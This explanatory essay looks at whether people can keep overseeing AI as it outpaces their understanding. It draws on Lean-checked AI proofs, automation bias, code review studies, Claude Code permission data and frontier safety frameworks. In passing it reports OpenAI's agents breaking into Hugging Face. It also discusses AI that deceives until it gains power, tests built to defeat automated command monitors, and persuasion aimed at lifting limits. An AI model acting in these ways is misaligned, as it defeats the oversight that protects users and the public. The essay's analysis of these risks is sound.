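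Until recently, such checks took too much work for most new mathematics. Cook (2026) estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would have needed 132,800 hours to put the 166-page paper into Lean. The estimate rests on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook, and it compares hours of human labour with elapsed hours. The saving is very large even if the guess is wrong by a factor of ten.

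Correct proofs can be very hard to read. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used AI to prove a similar result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. By late August, they had a version that Lean accepted. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent "the most horrendous I have ever read", and apologised for releasing another of their papers as "AI slop".

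People can therefore establish that a theorem is true without understanding its proof, however large the capability gap becomes. This is an exception to the third premise. But verifying a theorem doesn't tell mathematicians why it is true. Nor can it settle Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI may have benefited from the pair's unpublished work, because outsiders cannot inspect how OpenAI trained its model, as The Next Web points out.

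### A proof that people came to understand

A month later, two computer scientists showed that people can recover understanding after an AI system has got ahead of them. They worked on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. A related problem, finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, takes about n³. After decades without a substantial improvement, many researchers had hypothesized that none was possible.

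*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. For a list of a million numbers, the first method takes about 1 per cent fewer steps than n^2, before any extra overhead. The practical gain is negligible, but the result matters a great deal to theorists, who had used the assumed difficulty of these two problems as evidence that many others were difficult too.

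An Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on a certain problem about networks being hard to solve. Claude instead found a faster way to solve that problem, with no human input during the session. In September, Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who figured out how it worked, simplified and strengthened it, and found further uses for it.

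They can now explain it fairly simply. Multiplying two tables of numbers produces a third table, and Don Coppersmith published a fast way of doing this in 1982 for tables of a suitable shape. The new algorithm needs only some of the entries in the third table, so it skips the operations in Coppersmith's method that contribute only to the others. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with different algebraic identities, without success. Theorists had also spent years finding ways to convert 3SUM and many other problems into a problem that this algorithm solves, mainly to show that this problem was hard. It turned out to be easier than they thought, so the same conversions made the other problems easier too.

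Anthropic had the main results checked in Lean only after the paper was finished. A Lean certificate alone would have shown that the theorem was true. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also understood the method, so they could say where it stops working, which related problems remain hard as far as anyone knows, and which steps waste most of the possible gain. An overseer would want the same kind of knowledge about an AI system's work.

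This case is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The algorithm built on ideas that people already had, and two leading experts studied it, using Claude to help check details. Nobody had to act on the result before the experts understood it. AI systems will produce far more results than experts can study this closely.

### Stating the right theorem

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it does. If someone mistakenly defined "smooth flow" in Lean so that no flow met the definition, it would be trivial to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations have no smooth solution, and Lean would accept the proof. In January 2026, months before OpenAI's result, members of the Lean community discussed an earlier claimed proof about Navier–Stokes and the wording of its theorem (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2026).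 One member said the effort was at least helping to build a list of things to avoid.

The actual blowup proof raised a subtler question of the same kind, because OpenAI's fluid has a smooth outside force acting on it. OpenAI pointed out that the official description of the prize problem includes a version with such a force, and Quanta describes the problem the same way. The Next Web nevertheless left it to mathematicians to decide whether the proof met the prize's criteria. Checking the proof in Lean won't settle what the people who set the problem wanted to know.

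The theorem could at least be compared with an official description. Most of what people want from AI, such as "run this hospital well" or "don't mislead the customer", has no formal statement, and people who try to write one tend to leave things out. Lawyers and economists know this problem from contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract for the sale of peas that doesn't cover what happens if the peas are rotten. It describes contracts between people as "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete". Courts and customs fill many of the gaps. An AI system could fill them too, but somebody would then have to judge whether it had done so sensibly, which again requires understanding.

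Some useful properties can be stated formally. Cook mentions checking that a set of security policies is consistent. In *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre describes proposals to prove that people can always shut a program down. Engineers can already prove simple properties of quite short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will make such proofs possible for much more complex programs and properties, perhaps even for AI systems themselves. The results of 2026 make that hope more reasonable. But a proof that a company's software never pays an invoice without a manager's signature would not show that the manager was right to sign.

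### Limits that need no understanding

An overseer can restrict what a system can do even without being able to judge its work or state formally what it should achieve. If an agent has an account with £500 in it and no credit, it cannot spend more than £500, whatever its reasons. The limit has to apply to total spending, since an agent limited to £50 per purchase might make a thousand purchases.

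Narayanan and Kapoor list many restrictions that engineers already use. "Least privilege" means giving a program access only to what its task requires. A circuit breaker stops a process when a measurement crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges now use them to halt trading, following the "flash crash" of 2010. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state. Designers can also make actions reversible, so that people have time to find and undo mistakes. None of these requires anyone to follow the system's reasoning, but someone has to know enough about its surroundings to choose the threshold or recognise the safe state.

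All of these restrictions make a system less useful. An agent that cannot send email cannot send useful emails, and a trading system that stops in a crisis may miss the best trades of the year. Requiring a person to approve every action reduces usefulness the most. Narayanan and Kapoor think this removes so much of the benefit of automation that the person usually ends up approving actions without really checking them, or the company loses business to a less careful rival.

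Economists study this trade-off under the name of optimal delegation. Suppose a head office decides how much a branch manager may spend without permission. A higher limit lets the manager use local knowledge that head office lacks, but also leaves more room to waste money on the manager's own projects. Head office should therefore allow more freedom when the manager knows more and when their aims agree. Similarly, people give up more by keeping a fixed limit on AI systems as the systems become more capable, but they have no good grounds for relaxing the limit unless they can tell whether a system shares their aims. Carlier and Davidson add that economists who study delegation assume the limit holds, so their work doesn't help people find out whether an AI system could get round it.

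Limits on computing power have a further weakness, because the amount an AI system uses is a rough guide at best to how much its work matters. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, at a cost of several million dollars. Claude's session on the 3SUM problem took 16 million tokens, about 8,000 times fewer. A limit that stopped the Navier–Stokes project would have allowed the 3SUM session many times over, even though the 3SUM result overturned assumptions that a whole field relied on.

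The 3SUM result also gives a reason to doubt limits that people trust only because they have failed to get past them. The cryptographic constructions that Claude was supposed to improve depended on a problem being hard, and the main evidence for this was that people had failed to solve it efficiently. Engineers have the same kind of evidence when they consider an access barrier secure because none of them can get past it. Disconnecting the network cable is safer, but the system then can't do any work that needs a network.

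Aguirre would accept large losses of this sort. Even with caps on computing power strict enough to prevent superintelligence, Aguirre expects that AI built as a tool would still be an enormous industry. But people would go without anything that only larger systems could do, and nobody can say in advance how much that is.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that people can stay in control by such means. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and see it as a tool people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

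Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on a distinction between intelligence and power. They doubt that anyone can measure intelligence on a single scale, and they think the thing to worry about is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among these tools, so they think it should be compared with people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

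Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely. For people to lose control, though, capable systems must first acquire a lot of power. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent that, whereas many who fear superintelligence assume it can't be prevented and so try to ensure that powerful systems will have good aims. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on a system's power are, and should be, outside the system, so it can't escape them just by improving its own design. For example, a model that becomes twice as good at medicine still has no licence to prescribe drugs.

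If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the comprehension gap could grow a lot without much singularity drift. Companies would be tempted to hand AI larger tasks from end to end, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to restrain them, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Where the market fails to restrain them, regulators can make companies pay for the harm they cause, as they eventually did in mining and aviation. The essay leaves out military AI, where these pressures may be weaker.

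Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is important to their case because an extremely persuasive AI might talk people into removing the limits on it.

The mathematical results of 2026 only partly fit this picture. Claude found the 3SUM algorithm alone, where two experts had tried and failed, which makes it harder to believe that people will always add something essential. But those experts then worked with Claude to take the result further. Mathematics may also be more like chess, where Narayanan and Kapoor agree that machines far outperform people, than like running a government. And proving theorems gave neither OpenAI's agents nor Claude any authority over people, so the distinction between capability and power still holds.

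### Whether limits would hold against a much stronger system

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance much faster, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the difficulty of defining intelligence is a distraction. Size is also hard to define. A long thin snake may or may not be bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet is clearly bigger than both. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

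The group also sees no reason for AI's abilities to stop near the human level. Researchers found "superforecasters" who were better at political forecasting than the professional pundits, who in 1980 might have seemed as good as anyone could be. The researchers then did better still by combining the superforecasters' forecasts. This history makes it unwise for a safety plan to assume that AI's abilities will stop near the human level. It doesn't show that AI will beat the best teams by much, and the group concedes that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most fields.

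The AI Futures Project's evidence about how AI gains power is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They point to cautious institutions, such as hospitals that buy a prediction tool after long deliberation. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any hospital deciding that they should. A hospital can't limit an AI system's access to decisions if it doesn't know that its doctors are consulting one. AI companies also use their newest models in their own research, where little regulation slows them down.

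The two sides disagree less about control than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project agrees that restrictions and monitoring are an important part of safety, and that they might work indefinitely if AI stayed fairly weak. It thinks they are best suited to the early stages, when they can give people time to find something better. To explain why they would eventually fail as AI grew stronger, it borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, in which case nothing will.

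Spy agencies have good passwords, but they also check carefully whether their staff are loyal. Carlier and Davidson make a similar comparison with kings whose guards killed them. A guard strong enough to protect a king is also strong enough to kill him, so the king needs guards who don't want to.

Both comparisons assume that the AI system might want to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would give such a system much power. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, people would stop using it long before they put it in charge of a factory. This argument works well for systems that misbehave openly, but less well for a system that behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise. They regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. Limits can also fail against AI far less capable than Mossad,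 as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Making sure an AI system has good aims does not get round the third premise either. A spy agency vetting a recruit can draw on the recruit's past, the opinions of people who know them, and a lifetime's experience of human motives. Developers have much less evidence about an AI system. They can confine a system without understanding it for as long as the limits hold and people are willing to put up with them. If the system could defeat the limits, developers would need to know its aims, and nobody yet has a reliable way to discover those without understanding the system far better.

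## How people and organisations come to check less

Limits on an AI system protect people only while someone keeps applying them. The fourth premise of the drift argument is that people and institutions respond to a growing comprehension gap by checking less, which makes formal rules less effective. Psychologists studied how people supervise reliable machines in factories and cockpits long before anyone had to review a language model's work.

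### The supervisor's impossible task

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two resulting errors, overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it and following the system's advice when it is bad. Researchers have found both errors in aviation, and there is evidence of the bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias varies with the task, the design of the screen and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

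In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, put much of the blame on the job, whereas the word "bias" implies that the person is at fault. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over if it failed.

Taking over from an automated system is hard because unused skills fade. A former manual operator who has spent a long time watching the plant may be no better than a beginner, and has to step in just when something is wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing, which manual operators used to get by coming in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. The first people to supervise automated plants were former manual operators who still had their skills, but Bainbridge noted some concern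 about their successors, who could not be expected to have them.

People also struggle to monitor a display where almost nothing happens. In laboratory studies, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on one for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

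Bainbridge's most serious point, which applies directly to AI, is that if a computer makes the decisions because it makes them faster and better than people, the operator cannot check them as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, and it is not clear how to do that if human judgement was not good enough for the task. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". One remedy was to make the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator could follow, even when that was less efficient. Another was practice, either at the real controls for part of each shift or in a simulator. Because operators of the most successful automated systems hardly ever have to step in, those systems may need the most spending on training.

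### Whether skill fades

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for this effect because doctors already count what they find. The doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for growths called polyps, and AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one.

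In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared 795 procedures done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

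The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find, or something else may have changed at the centres. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

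A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures in the first phase, 26.7 per cent in the second and 27.2 per cent in the third. For inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, and the difference between the first and last phases nearly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each procedure.

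This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall to about 23 per cent. The software also did not help them find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better colonoscopies later, but it covered only six doctors.

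Randomised experiments outside medicine give a clearer answer to a narrower question, whether people do worse on their own after using AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for 10 to 15 minutes while they worked through a series of problems, then took it away without warning. In the best controlled of the three experiments, people who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the final fraction problems, against 77 per cent for those who had worked alone throughout. In a reading test the figures were 76 and 89 per cent. The AI group also skipped more questions in all three experiments, though in one the difference could have been due to chance. Nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day, or whether years of daily use would make it larger.

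People who asked AI for hints did about as well afterwards as people who had no AI, while those who asked for answers did worse. They chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect who they were. A similar pattern appeared among programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI, and found that AI impaired their understanding and their ability to read and debug code. Of the 52 engineers, those with AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz and those without averaged 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who used AI to ask about concepts scored at least 65 per cent, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent.

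Reviewers of AI-written code need to be able to read and debug it. But these engineers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they had, so the result applies more to the next generation of reviewers than to today's senior ones. Managers may also be slow to notice the problem. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people's scores with AI help overestimated how well they would do without it.

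Not every study finds harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites one in which people benefited from AI help with no detectable loss of skill afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't support a claim about whole populations in either direction, because the studies that can identify an effect are small and the large datasets don't record skill. That seems right. Relying on AI for answers probably slows learning, but it is much less certain that it makes experts forget what they know.

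### How people review AI-written code

Even skilled reviewers can miss errors if they don't read the work carefully. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about AI-assisted programming. A quarter said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and nearly all said they had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who said they read more carefully reported this less often, although people don't always describe their own habits accurately.

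Two experiments suggest that people can be less trusting of code when they are told AI wrote it, so automation bias may not fully explain why people check less. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 students and professionals to choose between two fixes for a security flaw, then told them that a person had written one and AI the other, although AI had written both. Most ignored the information, but there were signs that people tended to switch to the supposedly human fix. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners and found that they spent up to 60 per cent longer looking at complex code when it was labelled as AI-written.

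Wariness is useful only if it helps people find mistakes. Khojah and colleagues put faults in the code but did not measure how many their participants found. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes made a mistake that caused a visible failure, and sometimes made one that passed every automatic check. People readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed, with high confidence, the mistakes that passed the automatic checks, either because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault or because they misread the evidence they had.

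In interviews before the experiment, several AI users said they had got out of the habit of checking. One checked the system's work at first but stopped once it was clearly doing a good job. Another started checking again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. So people do respond to failures they notice, but a comprehension gap makes them less likely to notice.

On the software platform GitHub, people seem to review AI-written code about as often as human-written code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. In projects that received both kinds, people reviewed about 30 per cent of the AI-written proposals and 31 per cent of the human-written ones, so most of both kinds got no human review. About a quarter of people's comments on the AI-written proposals were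 instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2 per cent on the human-written ones. A project that counted comments as evidence of oversight would therefore overestimate how much people check AI-written code.

### Letting agents act without asking

A reviewer can catch a mistake in finished code before anyone uses it. But an agent that can delete files or send data may do harm immediately, so developers often have it ask permission first. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked permission before each action by default, though users could turn this off.

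People let AI agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the figure passed 40 per cent by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between one user message and the next), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

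That is a fair reading, but interruptions are a poor measure of oversight. In a sample of interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing information or corrections, and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more help. Anthropic points out that people can test software before they release it, so the same habits might work less well in law or medicine.

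Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission. That doesn't by itself show carelessness, because nearly all the requests may have been safe. To see whether people were checking, the company had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

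An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic has since made it the default for most individual and team subscribers, so auto mode approves or blocks actions and people see far fewer requests. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. But the gap is so large that it would probably remain in a fairer test, and Bainbridge would have expected the decline over a session.

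Whether the change weakened the guardrail depends on whether one counts the commands blocked or the people watching. The guardrail exists to block dangerous commands, and it now blocks more of them. But fewer people are watching, and somebody has to know when the automated check is failing. Even after improvements, the check missed 7 per cent of attacks in tests that Apollo Research designed to defeat it.

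### Carelessness or justified trust

People who stop checking a reliable system are often right to. Suppose a fraction p of an agent's actions are faulty, a reviewer recognises a fault with probability d, catching one saves an amount L, and each check costs c in time. Checking is worth the trouble when

p × d × L > c

A reviewer might spend 50p worth of time on each check, save £100 for each fault caught, and never miss a fault. If 1 in 100 of the agent's actions is faulty, each check saves £1 on average, so the reviewer should keep checking. If the agent improves until only 1 in 1,000 is faulty, the average saving drops to 10p, which is less than the check costs, so the reviewer should stop and would not be careless to do so.

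A reviewer also has good reason to stop checking if the agent stays just as faulty but becomes harder to follow, because a reviewer who recognises only one fault in ten also saves 10p per check. A comprehension gap can therefore make sensible people check less, and the drift argument needs this link between its first and fourth premises. The two cases look identical from the outside, because in both a reviewer has stopped checking after finding very little.

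Some of the evidence suggests that people check less because they have good reason to trust the AI. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Reviewing a plan is a better use of their attention because they can compare it with what they wanted. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked important work more closely.

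The paid testers' behaviour is harder to defend, because the planted command was as dangerous after 50 requests as after five, and nothing they had learned justified refusing it less often. Reviewers who feel confident while missing silent faults also have a wrong estimate of d, so their calculations are wrong even if they reason well. L in the formula is only the reviewer's own loss. If an agent leaks a hospital's records, most of the harm falls on the patients, so a programmer who checks only as much as is personally worthwhile will check too little for everyone else.

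### Fewer checks and weaker checks

How much protection people lose by checking less, or by understanding less of what they check, is a matter of arithmetic. If a reviewer checks n actions, the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − p × d)^n

Suppose again that 1 per cent of actions are faulty, and that an agent takes 300 of them.

| Actions checked | Share of faults the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding at least one fault |
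|---|---|---|
| 300 | All | 95% |
| 30 | All | 26% |
| 300 | One in ten | 26% |
| 30 | One in ten | 3% |

Cutting the number of checks to a tenth does as much harm as cutting the reviewer's ability to recognise faults to a tenth. If both happen, the reviewer will almost certainly find nothing. A recognition rate of one in ten is plausible, since Anthropic's testers caught only about one in seven dangerous commands that were meant to be obvious.

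Checking fewer actions is easier to notice than failing to recognise faults. A reviewer who has checked 30 of 300 actions knows that 270 remain, but one who has checked all 300 and found nothing will probably feel safe. By the rule used in drug trials, 300 clean results put the true fault rate below about 1 per cent, provided the reviewer would have recognised any fault. If the reviewer recognises only one fault in ten, the same results put the rate below about 10 per cent. That reviewer will think the agent more reliable than it is, and may then decide to check less.

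The calculation assumes that faults occur at random and that the reviewer picks actions at random. A reviewer who knows which actions are risky can do much better by checking those 30 first. People who reject plans but approve routine commands with little scrutiny may be doing something like this. Knowing where the risks are takes understanding, although usually less than judging every action does.

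### How organisations drift

An organisation can stop checking even if none of its members would have chosen to. This is organisational drift. It can happen without a comprehension gap, but the best-known accounts of it show how a gap could contribute.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave the standard explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). People at work have some freedom in how they do a job, within three limits. The organisation goes bankrupt if they are too inefficient, they cannot keep the job up if it is too laborious, and there is an accident if they are too careless. Managers push them to be more efficient by asking for savings, and they look for easier ways to work. Both pressures push them towards an accident.

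Dangerous industries use several layers of protection, so when one layer fails or somebody skips it, there is usually no visible harm to warn people of the danger. The shortcut seems safe and becomes the normal way to work. Meanwhile, people responsible for other layers take shortcuts too, each relying on the rest. Eventually an ordinary slip gets through every layer and causes an accident. Rasmussen argued against blaming the slip, because if that one had not caused the accident, another probably would have.

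The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced one such history in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, with rubber rings to seal the joints, and the design did not allow for hot gas damaging the rings. In 1981 a ring came back damaged from the second shuttle flight. Engineers studied it and concluded that the safety margin was sufficient. Damage on later flights no longer surprised them, and each safe return seemed to support their earlier judgement. As worse damage appeared, they widened the range they considered acceptable.

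The day before a launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting because the weather would be much colder than on any previous flight. They suspected that cold stiffened the rings but could not prove that the launch was unsafe, and their managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance, but stressed that the people involved had mostly followed their organisation's rules. They also did not fully understand the joint, which made the early damage easier to explain away.

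Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) adds that the bodies meant to prevent drift can take part in it. One of Dekker's cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a worn screw in its tail failed, killing 88 people. Over the years, the airline had lengthened the interval between greasings of that screw from about 300 flying hours to about 2,550. It did so in steps, each of which looked modest compared with the previous interval, and regulators accepted the changes.

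By June 2026, about half of the people who used the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking them first. Many of these rules were broad enough to let Claude run almost any command, and the share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Each rule saves its author a few seconds, and on most days nothing goes wrong. Legal duties of human oversight and competition between companies can slow or speed up this process, but it does not depend on either.

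### How aviation has resisted

Aviation is evidence that drift isn't inevitable, because flying has become much safer as cockpits have become more automated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated in 2024 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings in 1968 to 1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022. Better aircraft and automation itself account for part of this improvement, so it doesn't prove that pilots kept their skills. But it shows that an industry can automate heavily for half a century without its safeguards as a whole wearing away.

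Airlines do several of the things Bainbridge recommended. Pilots regularly practise in simulators for engine failures and other emergencies that most will never meet in the air. Since the 1970s, crews have also trained to question one another, so that a junior pilot will challenge a captain who is making a mistake.

The industry also works hard to give small failures the visibility that Rasmussen says they lack. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports of errors and near misses since 1976, and pilots who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Recorders log what each aircraft does, so airlines can spot risky landings that ended safely. After a crash, independent investigators publish the causes.

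In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found similar habits at other organisations that had far fewer accidents than expected for their kind of work, including air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor can stop a landing.

Aviation is still not immune. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew stalled an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. Four years later, the American regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Bainbridge had described the same problem thirty years earlier, and the industry responded by changing its training.

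AI oversight lacks some of aviation's advantages. A crash is obvious, whereas a silent fault in a program may never be noticed. Pilots face the same danger as their passengers. Airliners stay in service for decades, so lessons about them stay useful much longer than lessons about an AI model.

A technique from airport security should transfer fairly easily to the review of AI agents' work. Security systems sometimes add a false image of a weapon to the X-ray of a bag, then notify the screener at once that it was a test. This keeps screeners alert and shows managers how much the screeners miss. Anthropic's dangerous command was a test of the same kind, and companies could routinely run such tests on the people who review their agents' work. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it, but a reviewer who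 learns immediately that a fault was planted has no reason to blame the machine. However, an organisation can plant only faults that somebody already knows how to recognise.

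## What has happened to safety thresholds, audits and laws

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and governments weakened or postponed several rules meant to control AI, but also made some new ones. The fourth premise of the drift argument predicts the weakening, but a weakened rule counts as singularity drift only if it would have stayed intact had people understood the systems better.

### When a test cannot rule a danger out

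Frontier safety frameworks work as if-then rules. If tests show that a new model could, for example, seriously help someone make biological weapons, the developer has to add stronger safeguards before releasing it, or in some cases before training it further.

This requires tests that can tell dangerous models from harmless ones, and tests get worse at this as models improve. Suppose that 10 per cent of new models are dangerous, and that all of these pass a biology quiz, along with 20 per cent of the harmless ones. A model that passes then has a 36 per cent chance of being dangerous, and one that fails must be harmless. If harmless models later learn more biology and 95 per cent of them pass, a model that passes has only a 10.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, barely higher than before the test. Failing would still show that a model is harmless, but fewer than 5 per cent of models would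 fail.

Anthropic (2026) described a similar problem in February, when it announced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company said its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. This is close to Wiener's old worry that people might understand their machines too late.

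When a developer can't rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, it can apply the same safeguards as if the capability were confirmed, so doubt does not have to weaken safety rules. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it switched on stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI did the same in August 2026. Its framework has two levels, High and Critical. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company was already planning as though each new model might reach High in cybersecurity. Its models' best score in a hacking exercise had risen from 27 to 76 per cent in three months. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help,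 or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and suspending much of its other work with Astra until that work met stricter security rules. Automated detectors now inspect the internal activity of its most capable models and pass anything suspicious to AI systems that investigate it with more computing power. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers.

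OpenAI was also responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so the threshold doesn't fully explain its response. Still, not knowing what a model could do made the company more cautious, the opposite of what the fourth premise predicts. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results, so its caution depends on its willingness to keep accepting the downsides.

A dispute over the team that does this work began the same month. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its leaders for each kind of risk all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* describes a single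 change of leadership. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

The two sides agree on much of what the arrangement involves and mostly disagree about what to call it. Splitting up the work could bring the people who assess risks closer to the engineers, or it could leave nobody with an overall view. There is no sign that OpenAI made the change because its models had become hard to understand. If the change weakened a safeguard, the cause was probably commercial, since the company reportedly described it as streamlining before a stock-market flotation, and Sam Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests".

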